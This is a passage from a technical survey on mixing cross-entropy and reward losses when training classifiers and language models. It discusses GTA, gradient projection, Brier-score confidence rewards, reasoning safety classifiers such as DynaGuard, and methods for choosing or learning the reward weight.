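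The alternative is to supply the reasoning. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *CLSGen* for tasks such as predicting from hospital notes whether a patient will die soon after discharge. They prompt a language model for an explanation and a label, up to a fixed number of times, and keep the first well-formed explanation that comes with the right label. They then use cross-entropy to train a model on both the explanation and the label. The filter uses the same information as an agreement reward. If the model being trained wrote the explanations and labels itself, training on all those with the right label would be REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. But a fixed set of explanations doesn't improve as the model does, and it leaves out every case that the writing model never got right, which are probably the hardest.

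Training on labels alone can also destroy a language model's ability to reason in words. When Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to classify, its written verdicts began to diverge from its classification output almost immediately, and after the eleventh epoch the text it generated was mostly gibberish.

### How GTA combines the two losses

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, use cross-entropy and an agreement reward in the same training step. GTA stands for Guess–Think–Answer. The model first writes a guess at the label, then some reasoning about the guess and the input, and then a final answer, which may differ from the guess. Training works as follows:

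1. The model samples 16 complete outputs for each input.
2. Each output earns 1 point if it has the required three-part format and 1 point if the final answer matches the label.
3. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages and applies them to the reasoning and the answer. A mask excludes the guess.
4. Cross-entropy trains the guess towards the correct label. A second mask excludes everything else.
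5. The program compares the gradients of the two losses. If their dot product is positive, it adds them with equal weights of 1. Otherwise it discards the cross-entropy gradient and uses only the one from GRPO.

The result resembles the mixed loss at λ = 1, except that its two terms apply to different parts of the output and GRPO rescales the reward. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 also discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself, which the program updates from time to time.

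The first mask keeps the two losses from pushing the model's initial guess in opposite directions. Suppose the model guesses "positive", reconsiders, and correctly answers "negative". Without the mask, GRPO would reward every token in that output, including the wrong guess, while cross-entropy would make that guess less likely. Even with the mask, the losses can still interfere with each other because the same network weights produce all three parts of the output.

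Supervising the guess also makes the reward more informative. Once the guess is usually right, the reasoning starts from a good candidate, and fewer groups of 16 contain no correct answers. But the model might use its reasoning only to justify the guess. Zeng and colleagues show an example in which the model corrects a wrong guess, but they don't report how often this happens, or how often reasoning leads the model to abandon a right guess for a wrong answer.

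### Whether the reward improved GTA's accuracy

Zeng and colleagues tested three small language models on four datasets: film reviews with five levels of sentiment (SST-5), requests to a voice assistant (Amazon), tweets labelled with emotions (Emotion) and BBC news topics. The table gives test accuracy.

| Model | Dataset | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | SST-5 | 11.8% | 60.7% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
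| | Amazon | 54.8% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| | Emotion | 58.8% | 91.4% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| | BBC News | 81.5% | 97.7% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | SST-5 | 45.9% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| | Amazon | 69.0% | 92.6% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| | Emotion | 51.2% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| | BBC News | 80.4% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SST-5 | 38.4% | 59.9% | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| | Amazon | 19.6% | 91.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
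| | Emotion | 41.7% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| | BBC News | 34.3% | 97.4% | 91.3% | 97.5% |

Training with reward alone scored 1 to 19 points lower than training with cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons. On SST-5, GRPO still scored below GTA after 10,000 training steps. In an ablation, Zeng and colleagues kept the three-part format but trained the guess by reinforcement too, and Qwen2.5's accuracy on SST-5 fell from 61.6% to 57.4%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. So the labels, not the format, made GTA better than GRPO.

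The evidence that the reward adds anything to the labels is much weaker. GTA beat SFT by 0.1 to 1.3 points, averaging 0.6. On SST-5 with Qwen2.5, the gain is 19 of 2,210 test sentences. If there were 400 sentences that exactly one of the two models got right, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20. For Llama on Emotion, the gain is six of 2,000 tweets.

GTA won all twelve comparisons, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent. They aren't fully independent, because they share models and test sets. Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs or separate validation set, so it is unclear how much luck or model selection contributed. The whole recipe probably has a small real advantage. But GTA used far more computation than SFT, both in training and at test time, and Zeng and colleagues don't give the test accuracy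 of the guess alone. Without that figure, we can't tell how much the rewarded reasoning improved on the supervised guess.

Another of their experiments suggests why the gain is small. Before any fine-tuning, letting Qwen3 reason raised its accuracy by 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, GTA's advantage over SFT on the same model was less than one point. From labelled examples, a model learns conventions that it can't work out by reasoning, such as where these annotators drew the line between "negative" and "very negative". Once it knows them, it makes fewer errors that reasoning could correct.

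### Measuring gradient conflict

Two gradients conflict when a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The usual test is their cosine similarity,

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they conflict. Changing λ can't remove a conflict, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves the sign of the cosine unchanged.

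For an ordinary classifier with an agreement reward, the cosine between the two losses' gradients is exactly 1 on any single example, but it can be negative across a batch. In the earlier example of pointed ears, cross-entropy lowers the parameter with a net weight of 0.49, while the reward alone raises it with a net weight of 0.24. In GTA, the two losses apply to different words, so they can conflict even on one example.

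Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, measured the conflict between SFT and GRPO gradients while training a language model on mathematics with both. The conflict ratio averaged 0.505 over 100 steps and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. Unrelated gradients would give about the same ratio, whether it counts negative cosines or entries with opposite signs, because each occurs about half the time by chance. The paper instead interprets the ratio as evidence of a persistent source of difficulty.

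The same objection applies to their other measurement. They compared the weight changes from separate SFT and reinforcement runs and found opposite signs in 44.9% of parameters, slightly less than chance. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative cosine in 48.2% of batches in one training log for a shopping agent, although the supervision came from a teacher model instead of labels. None of these figures shows that the two kinds of training systematically oppose each other. The size of the cosine matters more than its sign, since almost no progress is lost at a value of −0.01.

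Joint training still did badly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement alone | 45.5 |
| Both losses together | 40.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement | 48.2 |
| Separate training, then merging | 49.3 |

A difference in scale may explain this better than a difference in direction. SFT changed the model's weights about 30 times as much as reinforcement did, so it could easily outweigh the reward in a combined loss. In Ren, Lu and colleagues' *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (2026), the weights changed by 6.5 with SFT on mathematics and by 0.78 with reinforcement. Cross-entropy on the model's own correct solutions changed them by 2.36, so much of the gap comes from imitating someone else's text. GTA applies cross-entropy only to a short label, so it may suffer less from this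 imbalance.

### Projection, separation and sequential training

If GTA's two gradients were as unrelated as those that Yuan and colleagues measured, its rule for conflicts would discard about half of the supervised updates. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the rule applied or what happens without it.

Projection is gentler, because it removes only the part of a gradient that opposes the other. Let r be the direction that raises the reward and s the direction that lowers cross-entropy. When r · s is negative, the program replaces s with

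s′ = s − [(s · r) / ‖r‖²] r.

This makes s′ · r = 0, so to a first approximation the combined step r + s′ raises the reward as fast as r alone. Yu and colleagues prove that s′ is the closest vector to s that doesn't oppose r. But optimizers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's update and add momentum, which can bring back some of the conflict.

For example, the vectors r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2) have a cosine similarity of −0.45. For each rule, the table shows the combined step and its dot products with r and s, which measure progress on the two objectives.

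| Rule | Step | Progress on reward | Progress on cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| GTA: use r only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Project s, keep r | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Project r, keep s | (−0.2, 2.4) | −0.2 | 5 |
| Project both | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 |

GTA's rule makes cross-entropy worse here, although most of s did not harm the reward. PCGrad, the earlier method that inspired GTA's rule, projects both gradients. If only one is projected, the gradient left intact should be that of the more important objective.

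The gains from projection vary widely. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, trained agents to operate phone apps and projected the SFT gradient whenever it conflicted with GRPO's. This raised the accuracy of individual steps from 81.9% to 82.1%. When the program also adjusted the weight of SFT during training, projection added only 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues added projection to three existing training recipes. Success rates rose by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 points on household tasks, and changed by +3.6, +3.9 and −0.3 points on shopping tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 15.9-point gain may be partly due to an unlucky run without projection.

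Another remedy is to separate the losses. Yao and colleagues' program uses SFT only when none of the sampled outputs earns full reward, which is when GRPO provides the least training signal. This did slightly better than applying SFT to every example (81.9% against 81.7%). Yuan and colleagues go further and train two separate models. They subtract the original weights from each, keep the largest 30% of the changes, and add a weighted combination back to the original model. They intended the pruning to reduce sign conflicts, but leaving it out lowered the average score only from 49.3 to 49.1, which is more evidence that such conflicts weren't the main problem.

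The simplest option is sequential training, with SFT first and reinforcement learning second. No training step combines the two gradients, though the second stage can still undo part of the first. Sequential training scored within about a point of merging, and developers of safety classifiers have mostly chosen it.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Reasoning makes a classifier's probabilities harder to interpret. Once a model has written "so this review is negative", it will give the label "negative" a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning was unsound. So developers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number after the answer. A 0/1 reward doesn't depend on that number, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. The reward is also zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher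 expected reward than "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that the number matters. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

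Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. And among answers with accurate confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Both parts follow from expanding the expected reward of an answer that is right with probability p:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p, and the p² that remains increases with p.

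The second part doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 60% and a dog with probability 40%, and certainly doesn't show a fox. The table gives the expected reward for each answer when the model's stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct.

| Answer | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score |
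|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 60% confident | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Dog, 40% confident | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| Fox, 0% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is only the Brier score or only the log score, the model does best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a reward of λ for correctness prevents this only if, at every stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score it has no upper limit, so no finite λ works for every q.

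They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some paragraphs were missing, so the model couldn't always know the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
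|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 0/1 reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the 0/1 reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence every time. The Brier term removed nearly all of this error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, the 0/1 reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term halved the error but still left it at 0.21.

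The separate confidence classifier is a second language model, trained by cross-entropy to predict whether the first one's answers are right. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA. On mathematics, the two approaches had the same calibration error (0.10), and the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The main advantage of the Brier term is therefore that one model can both answer questions and estimate its confidence. The model also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty, which raised the average output length on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the analysis at test time reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only to 0.09. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

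A classifier with a fixed set of labels can take the simpler option of reading off a probability before the reasoning starts. Yoon and colleagues add a separate output for this and train it with cross-entropy. In GTA, the probabilities of the guess could serve the same purpose, since only cross-entropy trains them directly. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether these probabilities are calibrated.

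### Safety classifiers

Chatbot developers use safety classifiers to check requests and replies for harmful content. Reasoning helps these classifiers because the rules can be long and can change after training, and because a reviewer may want to know which rule a reply broke. Models that judge which of two answers is better pose the same training problem, since their datasets record the winner but usually not the reasons.

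In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to check a conversation against rules that the user writes, such as a ban on offering refunds. They train it with one epoch of SFT on 80,000 examples, a third of which include reasoning before the label, and then with GRPO on 11,000 examples. Other language models wrote the reasoning and most of the labels for the new rules, with GPT-4o judging one rule at a time. The reward can therefore only be as good as those labels, though the labels agreed well with three human annotators on a sample of 743 difficult cases.

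The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard outperformed GPT-4o-mini on a test set whose rules don't appear in the training data. Its training combines new labels, written reasoning and GRPO, so this result doesn't show what the reward contributed. A comparison with SFT alone on the same labels and reasoning would isolate the reward's contribution.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a classifier for text and images whose design is close to GTA's. The model first gives a quick verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", then can reason through the rules one by one before its final answer. Training starts with SFT on about three million examples, more than a million of which include written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the right final verdict and the right category of harm. As in GTA, a mask excludes the first verdict from the reinforcement update, here to stop it from anchoring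 the reasoning. When the rules changed at test time, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. That gain reflects the data, SFT and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show an advantage over cross-entropy alone either.

Reasoning also takes time, which matters for a classifier that checks every message, so both DynaGuard and SingGuard can answer without it. DynaGuard's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was only 1.3 points lower in this fast mode than with reasoning. SingGuard also has a hybrid mode that reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain. *LPG* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, reports a delay of 258 milliseconds for the four-billion-parameter DynaGuard.

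Training also takes more computation, because the model must generate many complete outputs for each example. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics comparison, SFT took 192 GPU-hours, SFT followed by reinforcement learning took 1,040, and training on both losses together took 1,064. A safety classifier's outputs are usually shorter than mathematical solutions, so the ratio may be smaller, but a developer should still compare the reward stage with spending the same budget on more labelled examples.

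## Choosing and learning the weight of the reward

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies J by c, and λ(cJ) = (λc)J, so only the product λc affects training. A reward of 100 for a right answer with λ = 0.05 gives the same training as a reward of 1 with λ = 5.

### How normalization changes λ

Many reinforcement learning programs subtract the batch's mean reward from each reward and divide by the batch's standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, notes that this often helps because policy gradients are sensitive to the size of the advantages, but that it also changes the direction of the exact gradient. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that, after such normalization, multiplying the rewards by a positive number does not change the policy gradient. A designer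 who wants to strengthen the reward term therefore can't do so by multiplying all rewards by 10, and would have to change λ instead.

Normalization also changes the reward's effective weight during training, even if λ is fixed. If a share *a* of the sampled answers is right, 0/1 rewards have a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)), and dividing by it turns λ into λ/√(a(1 − a)). In a large batch, the effective weight falls from about 32λ for an untrained ImageNet classifier with 0.1% accuracy to 2λ at 50%, then rises to about 10λ at 99%.

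Some methods deliberately correct for scale. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) rewrites the reinforcement loss as a likelihood loss. This introduces a normalizing constant, which the paper absorbs into the reward's weight to preserve the balance with the supervised losses. *WTF?!* (2026), on training image generators with rewards, compares the typical sizes of two quantities: the generator's velocity, which moves noise towards an image, and the reward gradient. It multiplies λ by the ratio of the first to the second. Without this scaling, according to the paper, λ needs tuning "by orders of magnitude per reward".

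In a classifier with an agreement reward, matching gradient sizes one example at a time would stop the reward from weighting examples differently. The gradient of J is p times as long as the cross-entropy gradient, so matching them means replacing λ with λ/p. The multiplier on the cross-entropy gradient then changes from 1 + λp to 1 + (λ/p)p = 1 + λ for every example, which only makes the step larger.

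### Weights in published systems

Published weights vary widely. At the high end, *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write chest X-ray reports with a weight of 0.99 on the reward and 0.01 on cross-entropy. In the table, λ is each system's reward weight divided by its cross-entropy weight.

| System | What the reward trains | Reward | λ |
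|---|---|---|---|
| Malashin's ensemble | Which classifier to call | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
| EVA | Where to look | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| GTA | Reasoning and final answer | Standardized in groups of 16 | 1 |
| AdaFuse | Which patient data to use | Log-likelihood and ranking | 3.3 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | Class probabilities | 0 or 1 | 40 |
| Radiology reports | Text of the report | Standardized in groups of 5 | 99 |

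The largest λ is almost 10,000 times the smallest, but the values aren't comparable because the rewards have different scales and train different things. Malashin's λ of 0.01 is also ambiguous, because the printed formula sums the reward loss over all images in a batch. If the code does the same but averages the cross-entropy, as PyTorch does by default, the effective λ is 1 for a batch of 100 images.

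Also, only the reinforcement loss in that system trains the part that chooses classifiers. With plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.01 divides that part's learning rate by 100. With Adam, the weight would have almost no effect. λ balances the two losses only where both train the same parameters.

### The AdaFuse ablation

Qu and colleagues put the adjustable weight on the supervised loss instead, so raising that weight lowers λ. They also added an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep trying different combinations of patient data. Their reward was 0.7 times the log-likelihood of the correct diagnosis plus 0.3 times a ranking score. The table lists every setting they tested.

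| Supervised weight | Entropy bonus | Reward | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Both parts | 0.762 |
| 0 | Yes | Both parts | 0.696 |
| 0 | No | Both parts | 0.689 |
| 0.3 | No | Both parts | 0.610 |
| 1.0 | No | Both parts | 0.641 |
| 0.3 | Yes | Ranking only | 0.647 |
| 0.3 | Yes | Log-likelihood only | 0.637 |

Qu and colleagues report that raising the supervised weight from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the AUC from 0.762 to 0.641, and they attribute the fall to the weaker influence of the reward. But the row for 1.0, as printed, also lacks the entropy bonus, so it should be compared with the row for 0.3 without the bonus, which has an AUC of 0.610. In that comparison, the higher supervised weight raised the AUC by 0.031. If the label is a misprint and the run did include the bonus, the original comparison is valid.

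The other rows don't form a clear pattern either. Without the bonus, the AUC goes from 0.689 to 0.610 to 0.641 as the supervised weight rises from 0 to 0.3 to 1.0. Chance could produce much of this variation, because moving one of the test set's 28 cancer patients from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 0.036. Qu and colleagues report one result per setting and don't describe a separate validation set, so they may have chosen the best row by its test result.

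If an ablation on one task changes one thing at a time and repeats each run, it can show that a particular system is sensitive to its weights, but it can't determine the weight for another system. The value of 0.3 applies to this reward, which uses the values 0.7 and 0.3, and to a setup with frozen classifiers, where the supervised loss changes only the encoders that feed them.

### What happens when training sets the weight

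To avoid tuning λ by hand, an engineer might make it a trainable parameter. The derivative of L = CE − λJ with respect to λ is −J, so each gradient descent step raises λ whenever the expected reward J is positive, and nothing in the loss limits its growth. At a learning rate of 0.001 and J = 0.5, plain gradient descent adds 0.0005 to λ per step, or 50 over 100,000 steps. The loss falls towards minus infinity even if the classifier stops improving.

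A negative expected reward lowers λ. With rewards of 1 and −1, J is 2p − 1, so λ falls while p is below 0.5. If λ drops below zero, the reward term penalizes correct answers.

Making the weights sum to one keeps the loss finite, but doesn't help otherwise. Consider

L = w CE + (1 − w)(1 − p), with w between 0 and 1.

On one example, the derivative with respect to w is −log p − (1 − p). This is never negative, because log p ≤ p − 1, and it is zero only at p = 1. Gradient descent therefore lowers w until the cross-entropy term disappears. The derivative is 5.9 at p = 0.001, 0.19 at p = 0.5 and 0.005 at p = 0.9, so w falls fastest when the classifier has learned least. The loss then contains only the reward, and Osband's ImageNet classifier reached only about 4% accuracy when trained on that objective.

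The weight moves this way because 1 − p is smaller than −log p, not because it is the better objective. If the second term were 10(1 − p), it would exceed −log p for every p between about 0.00005 and 1, and training would raise w to 1 and drop the reward. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) warns more generally that weights learned directly on a plain weighted sum of losses quickly converge to zero.

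### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues add a penalty that makes small weights costly. They studied multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. For a task that predicts a number y, they assume that the labels scatter around the network's output f with a standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood of a label is then, apart from a constant,

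(y − f)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

For classification, a task's loss is CE/σ² + log σ, where CE is the cross-entropy and σ is learned for each task along with the network. A larger σ reduces the weight on the cross-entropy but raises the log σ term. The formula comes from an approximation that is exact only at σ = 1.

Using the classification form for both parts of the mixed loss gives

CE/σ₁² + (1 − J)/σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

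Setting the derivatives to zero gives σ₁² = 2CE and σ₂² = 2(1 − J), so the reward weight settles at

λ = σ₁²/σ₂² = CE/(1 − J).

If every example has the same p, λ is 6.9 at p = 0.001, 1.39 at p = 0.5 and 1.05 at p = 0.9. This prevents the collapse, but λ depends on an arbitrary constant in the reward loss. Writing the loss as 2 − J leaves its gradient unchanged but lowers λ from 1.39 to 0.46 at p = 0.5. Writing it as −J lets the weight grow without bound again, because the penalty only limits the weight when the loss is positive.

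A policy-gradient loss estimated from samples can also be negative. *SuperRL* (2025) describes a variant that applies uncertainty weighting to such a loss and a supervised one, with penalties intended to keep either weight from reaching zero. The penalties don't stop a weight from growing too large. For a two-class classifier at p = 0.9, the REINFORCE loss with the expected reward as its baseline averages −0.20. If the loss stayed at that value during training, its learned weight would grow without limit.

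The noise assumption is also a poor fit. Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood, but 1 − p isn't, so the σ for 1 − p doesn't measure label noise. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out that the method automatically lowers the weight of tasks with noisy annotations, so it does respond to wrong labels in a useful direction. With ten classes and 40% uniform label noise, a classifier that reports the true label frequencies has a cross-entropy of 1.55 and an expected accuracy of 0.38, which gives λ = 2.5. That is still far below the 40 that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

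Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, found that learned weights adapt slowly and that the method tends to overfit. From a poor starting value, the weights took about 100 epochs, a quarter of the run, to recover. One likely reason for the overfitting is that a task's weight grows as its training loss approaches zero, so the network keeps training on examples it has already fitted. To avoid the slow adaptation, they compute the best weights directly from the current losses, as in the formula for λ above, then smooth these weights with a softmax whose temperature the engineer has to tune.

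### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, balance the sizes of the gradients instead of the losses. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) sets out the procedure. In outline, the program

1. starts every task's weight at 1
2. measures the length of each task's weighted gradient on a shared layer, usually the last, and averages these lengths
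3. computes how far each loss has fallen from its starting value, compared with the other tasks
4. sets each task a target length, equal to the average length times the task's relative remaining loss raised to a power α
5. adjusts the task weights to bring the lengths closer to their targets, then updates the network.

So a task that learns slowly gets a larger gradient. The method assumes that tasks should progress at similar rates, and α sets how strictly it enforces this.

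Equal progress is a strange aim for the mixed loss, because both terms improve when p rises. With α = 0, GradNorm requires the two gradients to have equal lengths. If every example has the same p, this means λ = 1/p, which is 1,000 for an untrained ImageNet classifier and 1.1 at p = 0.9. This λ only doubles the step while all the examples are equal, but once a few images reach a higher p than the rest, their gradients dominate the step. GradNorm would also lower λ as the classifier improved, whereas Osband's results favour adding the reward late.

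### Choosing the weight on held-out data

An engineer can avoid these problems by evaluating λ on examples not used in training. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of data, because expected accuracy favours sharper predictions and therefore a large λ. Log-loss is a better measure for someone who needs reliable probabilities.

The simplest method is to train several classifiers with different fixed weights and keep the best. Other methods adjust the weight within a single run. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that set the weight from the correctness, diversity or uncertainty of a model's answers. *LAPO* (2026) updates a weight for mixing SFT and reinforcement after every reinforcement step. It compares answers from the current model and a mixed one on 100 held-out prompts, which adds about 10% to the computation for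 generating answers. With so few prompts, the comparison is noisy. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 of them, chance alone typically produces a gap of four or five correct answers between the models.

A meta-gradient estimates how a small change in the weight would affect later performance. He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, use one to balance SFT and reinforcement for long-term task performance. A version that looks only one step ahead would be risky. If η is the learning rate and V is the held-out loss, one training step changes V with λ at the rate

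dV/dλ = η ∇V · ∇J.

If V is minus the held-out expected accuracy, its derivative with respect to λ is negative whenever the training and held-out gradients of expected accuracy have a positive dot product. The program raises λ at each step where this holds, so λ can grow without limit on held-out data, just as it did on training data. To prevent this, the program has to measure the effect of λ over more steps, limit λ or keep the total step length fixed.

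Rules based on the current reward also need tuning. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) tests a supervised weight equal to a threshold minus the mean reward, or zero once the mean reward passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a model with a mean reward of 0.3 gets a supervised weight of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made results on a tool-use task significantly worse. The paper concludes that the rule isn't necessarily simpler to tune, because it replaces one setting with another.

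### Learned weights compared with tuned constants

The original papers reported that learned weights performed at least as well as constant ones. On small street-scene images, Kendall and colleagues reached a depth error of 0.53 pixels with uncertainty weighting, compared with 0.57 for the best constant weights found by grid search. The GradNorm paper reported that its method matched or beat exhaustive searches for constant weights.

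Later comparisons are less favourable. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on three computer vision datasets with two or three tasks each. The table shows the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

| Weights | NuScenes | Cityscapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −1.1% | −10.6% | −1.0% |
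| Best constants from 20 runs | +0.4% | +1.4% | +6.7% |
| Uncertainty weighting | −1.0% | −5.7% | +3.1% |
| GradNorm | −1.1% | −12.1% | −1.0% |
| AutoScale | +0.4% | 0.0% | +5.7% |

Tuned constants did best, although taking the best of 20 runs overstates their advantage a little. Tuning them also took a lot of computation, since a single run on NuScenes took 156 hours. AutoScale came close in one run. It adjusted the weights during the first fifth of training to balance the tasks' gradients better, then kept them fixed. GradNorm did no better than equal weights and made each step take about 2.5 to 3 times as long.

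The size of the network affects the ranking of the weighting methods. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that on Cityscapes, with a small shared network, tuned constants performed 1.9% worse than separate networks and uncertainty weighting performed 9.0% worse. With a ResNet-50, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. They also concluded that earlier studies disagreed mainly because those studies hadn't tuned the learning rate for each method. Tuning the learning rate matters here too, because raising λ enlarges the updates.

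Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, retrained with the weights that adaptive methods had settled on, now held constant. The constant weights nearly matched the best adaptive method on all three problems, but they could be unstable. On a chemistry dataset, one set gave results from about 50% to 95% worse than separate networks. In a test that combined recognizing one digit with redrawing another, uncertainty weighting did worse than equal weights (−13.7% against −9.0%).

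Of these studies, the closest to ordinary classification is *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species*, in which Vali Zadeh and Tomforde (2026) trained networks to recognize both a bird's species and its type of call. The best weighting depended on the network, how much of it they retrained, and which task mattered more. GradNorm consistently gave the weakest results for species.

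All these experiments balance supervised tasks, without a reward. The case for a tuned constant is probably stronger in the mixed loss, because it has only one weight to search. Five values, such as 0, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, cover a wide range for an agreement reward. The engineer should retune the learning rate for each value and repeat the best few with new random seeds.

### Rewards that differ by class

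A designer may want some right answers to count more than others, for instance when a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm. Let rₖ be the reward for correctly answering class k, with 0 for any wrong answer. If the true probability of class k is μₖ, the expected reward is

J = Σₖ μₖ rₖ πₖ.

Under reward alone, the best the classifier can do is to put all its probability on the class with the highest μₖrₖ.

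Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and the reward is 20 for a correct "disease" and 1 for a correct "healthy". Answering "disease" earns 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, and answering "healthy" earns 0.9, so the classifier will answer "disease" for every such patient. Among 1,000 of them, it finds all 100 who are ill and raises 900 false alarms. With these rewards, it answers "disease" for anyone whose risk exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. That policy is right if a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if the designer picked 20 only because the disease was rare in the training data.

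In the mixed loss, the switch depends on λ. The earlier two-class equation still holds, with d = 20μ − (1 − μ), which is 1.1 for this patient.

| λ | Reported risk when the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 84% |
| Reward alone | 100% |

Above a λ of about 1.45, "disease" becomes the most probable class. An equal reward for all classes can never do this.

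Normalization can cancel the class rewards. Sampled answers earn 20 or 0 on a sick patient's scan and 1 or 0 on a healthy patient's, but GRPO removes this difference in scale when it divides by each group's standard deviation. A program that uses GRPO has to apply the class weights after normalization.

Class rewards also do little for rare examples that the network hasn't begun to learn. They change the cross-entropy multiplier to 1 + λrp, where r is the reward for the correct class. At λ = 1 and r = 20, a sick patient at p = 0.01 gets a multiplier of only 1.2, compared with 20 under an ordinary class weight of 20. But Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, observed that heavy class weights can leave a network at a saddle point for the rare classes, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, which hurts accuracy on new examples.

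A reward for finding more cases can also bring more false alarms, as it did in the radiology system. Chen, Jin and colleagues reward each report for its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, and its recall, the share of real findings that it reports. During training they vary the balance between the two at random and tell the model which balance applies, so a user can choose one later. Their main results give precision a weight of 30% and recall a weight of 70%. Recall rose from 0.396 in a version rewarded only for its wording to 0.656, while precision fell from 0.546 to 0.505.

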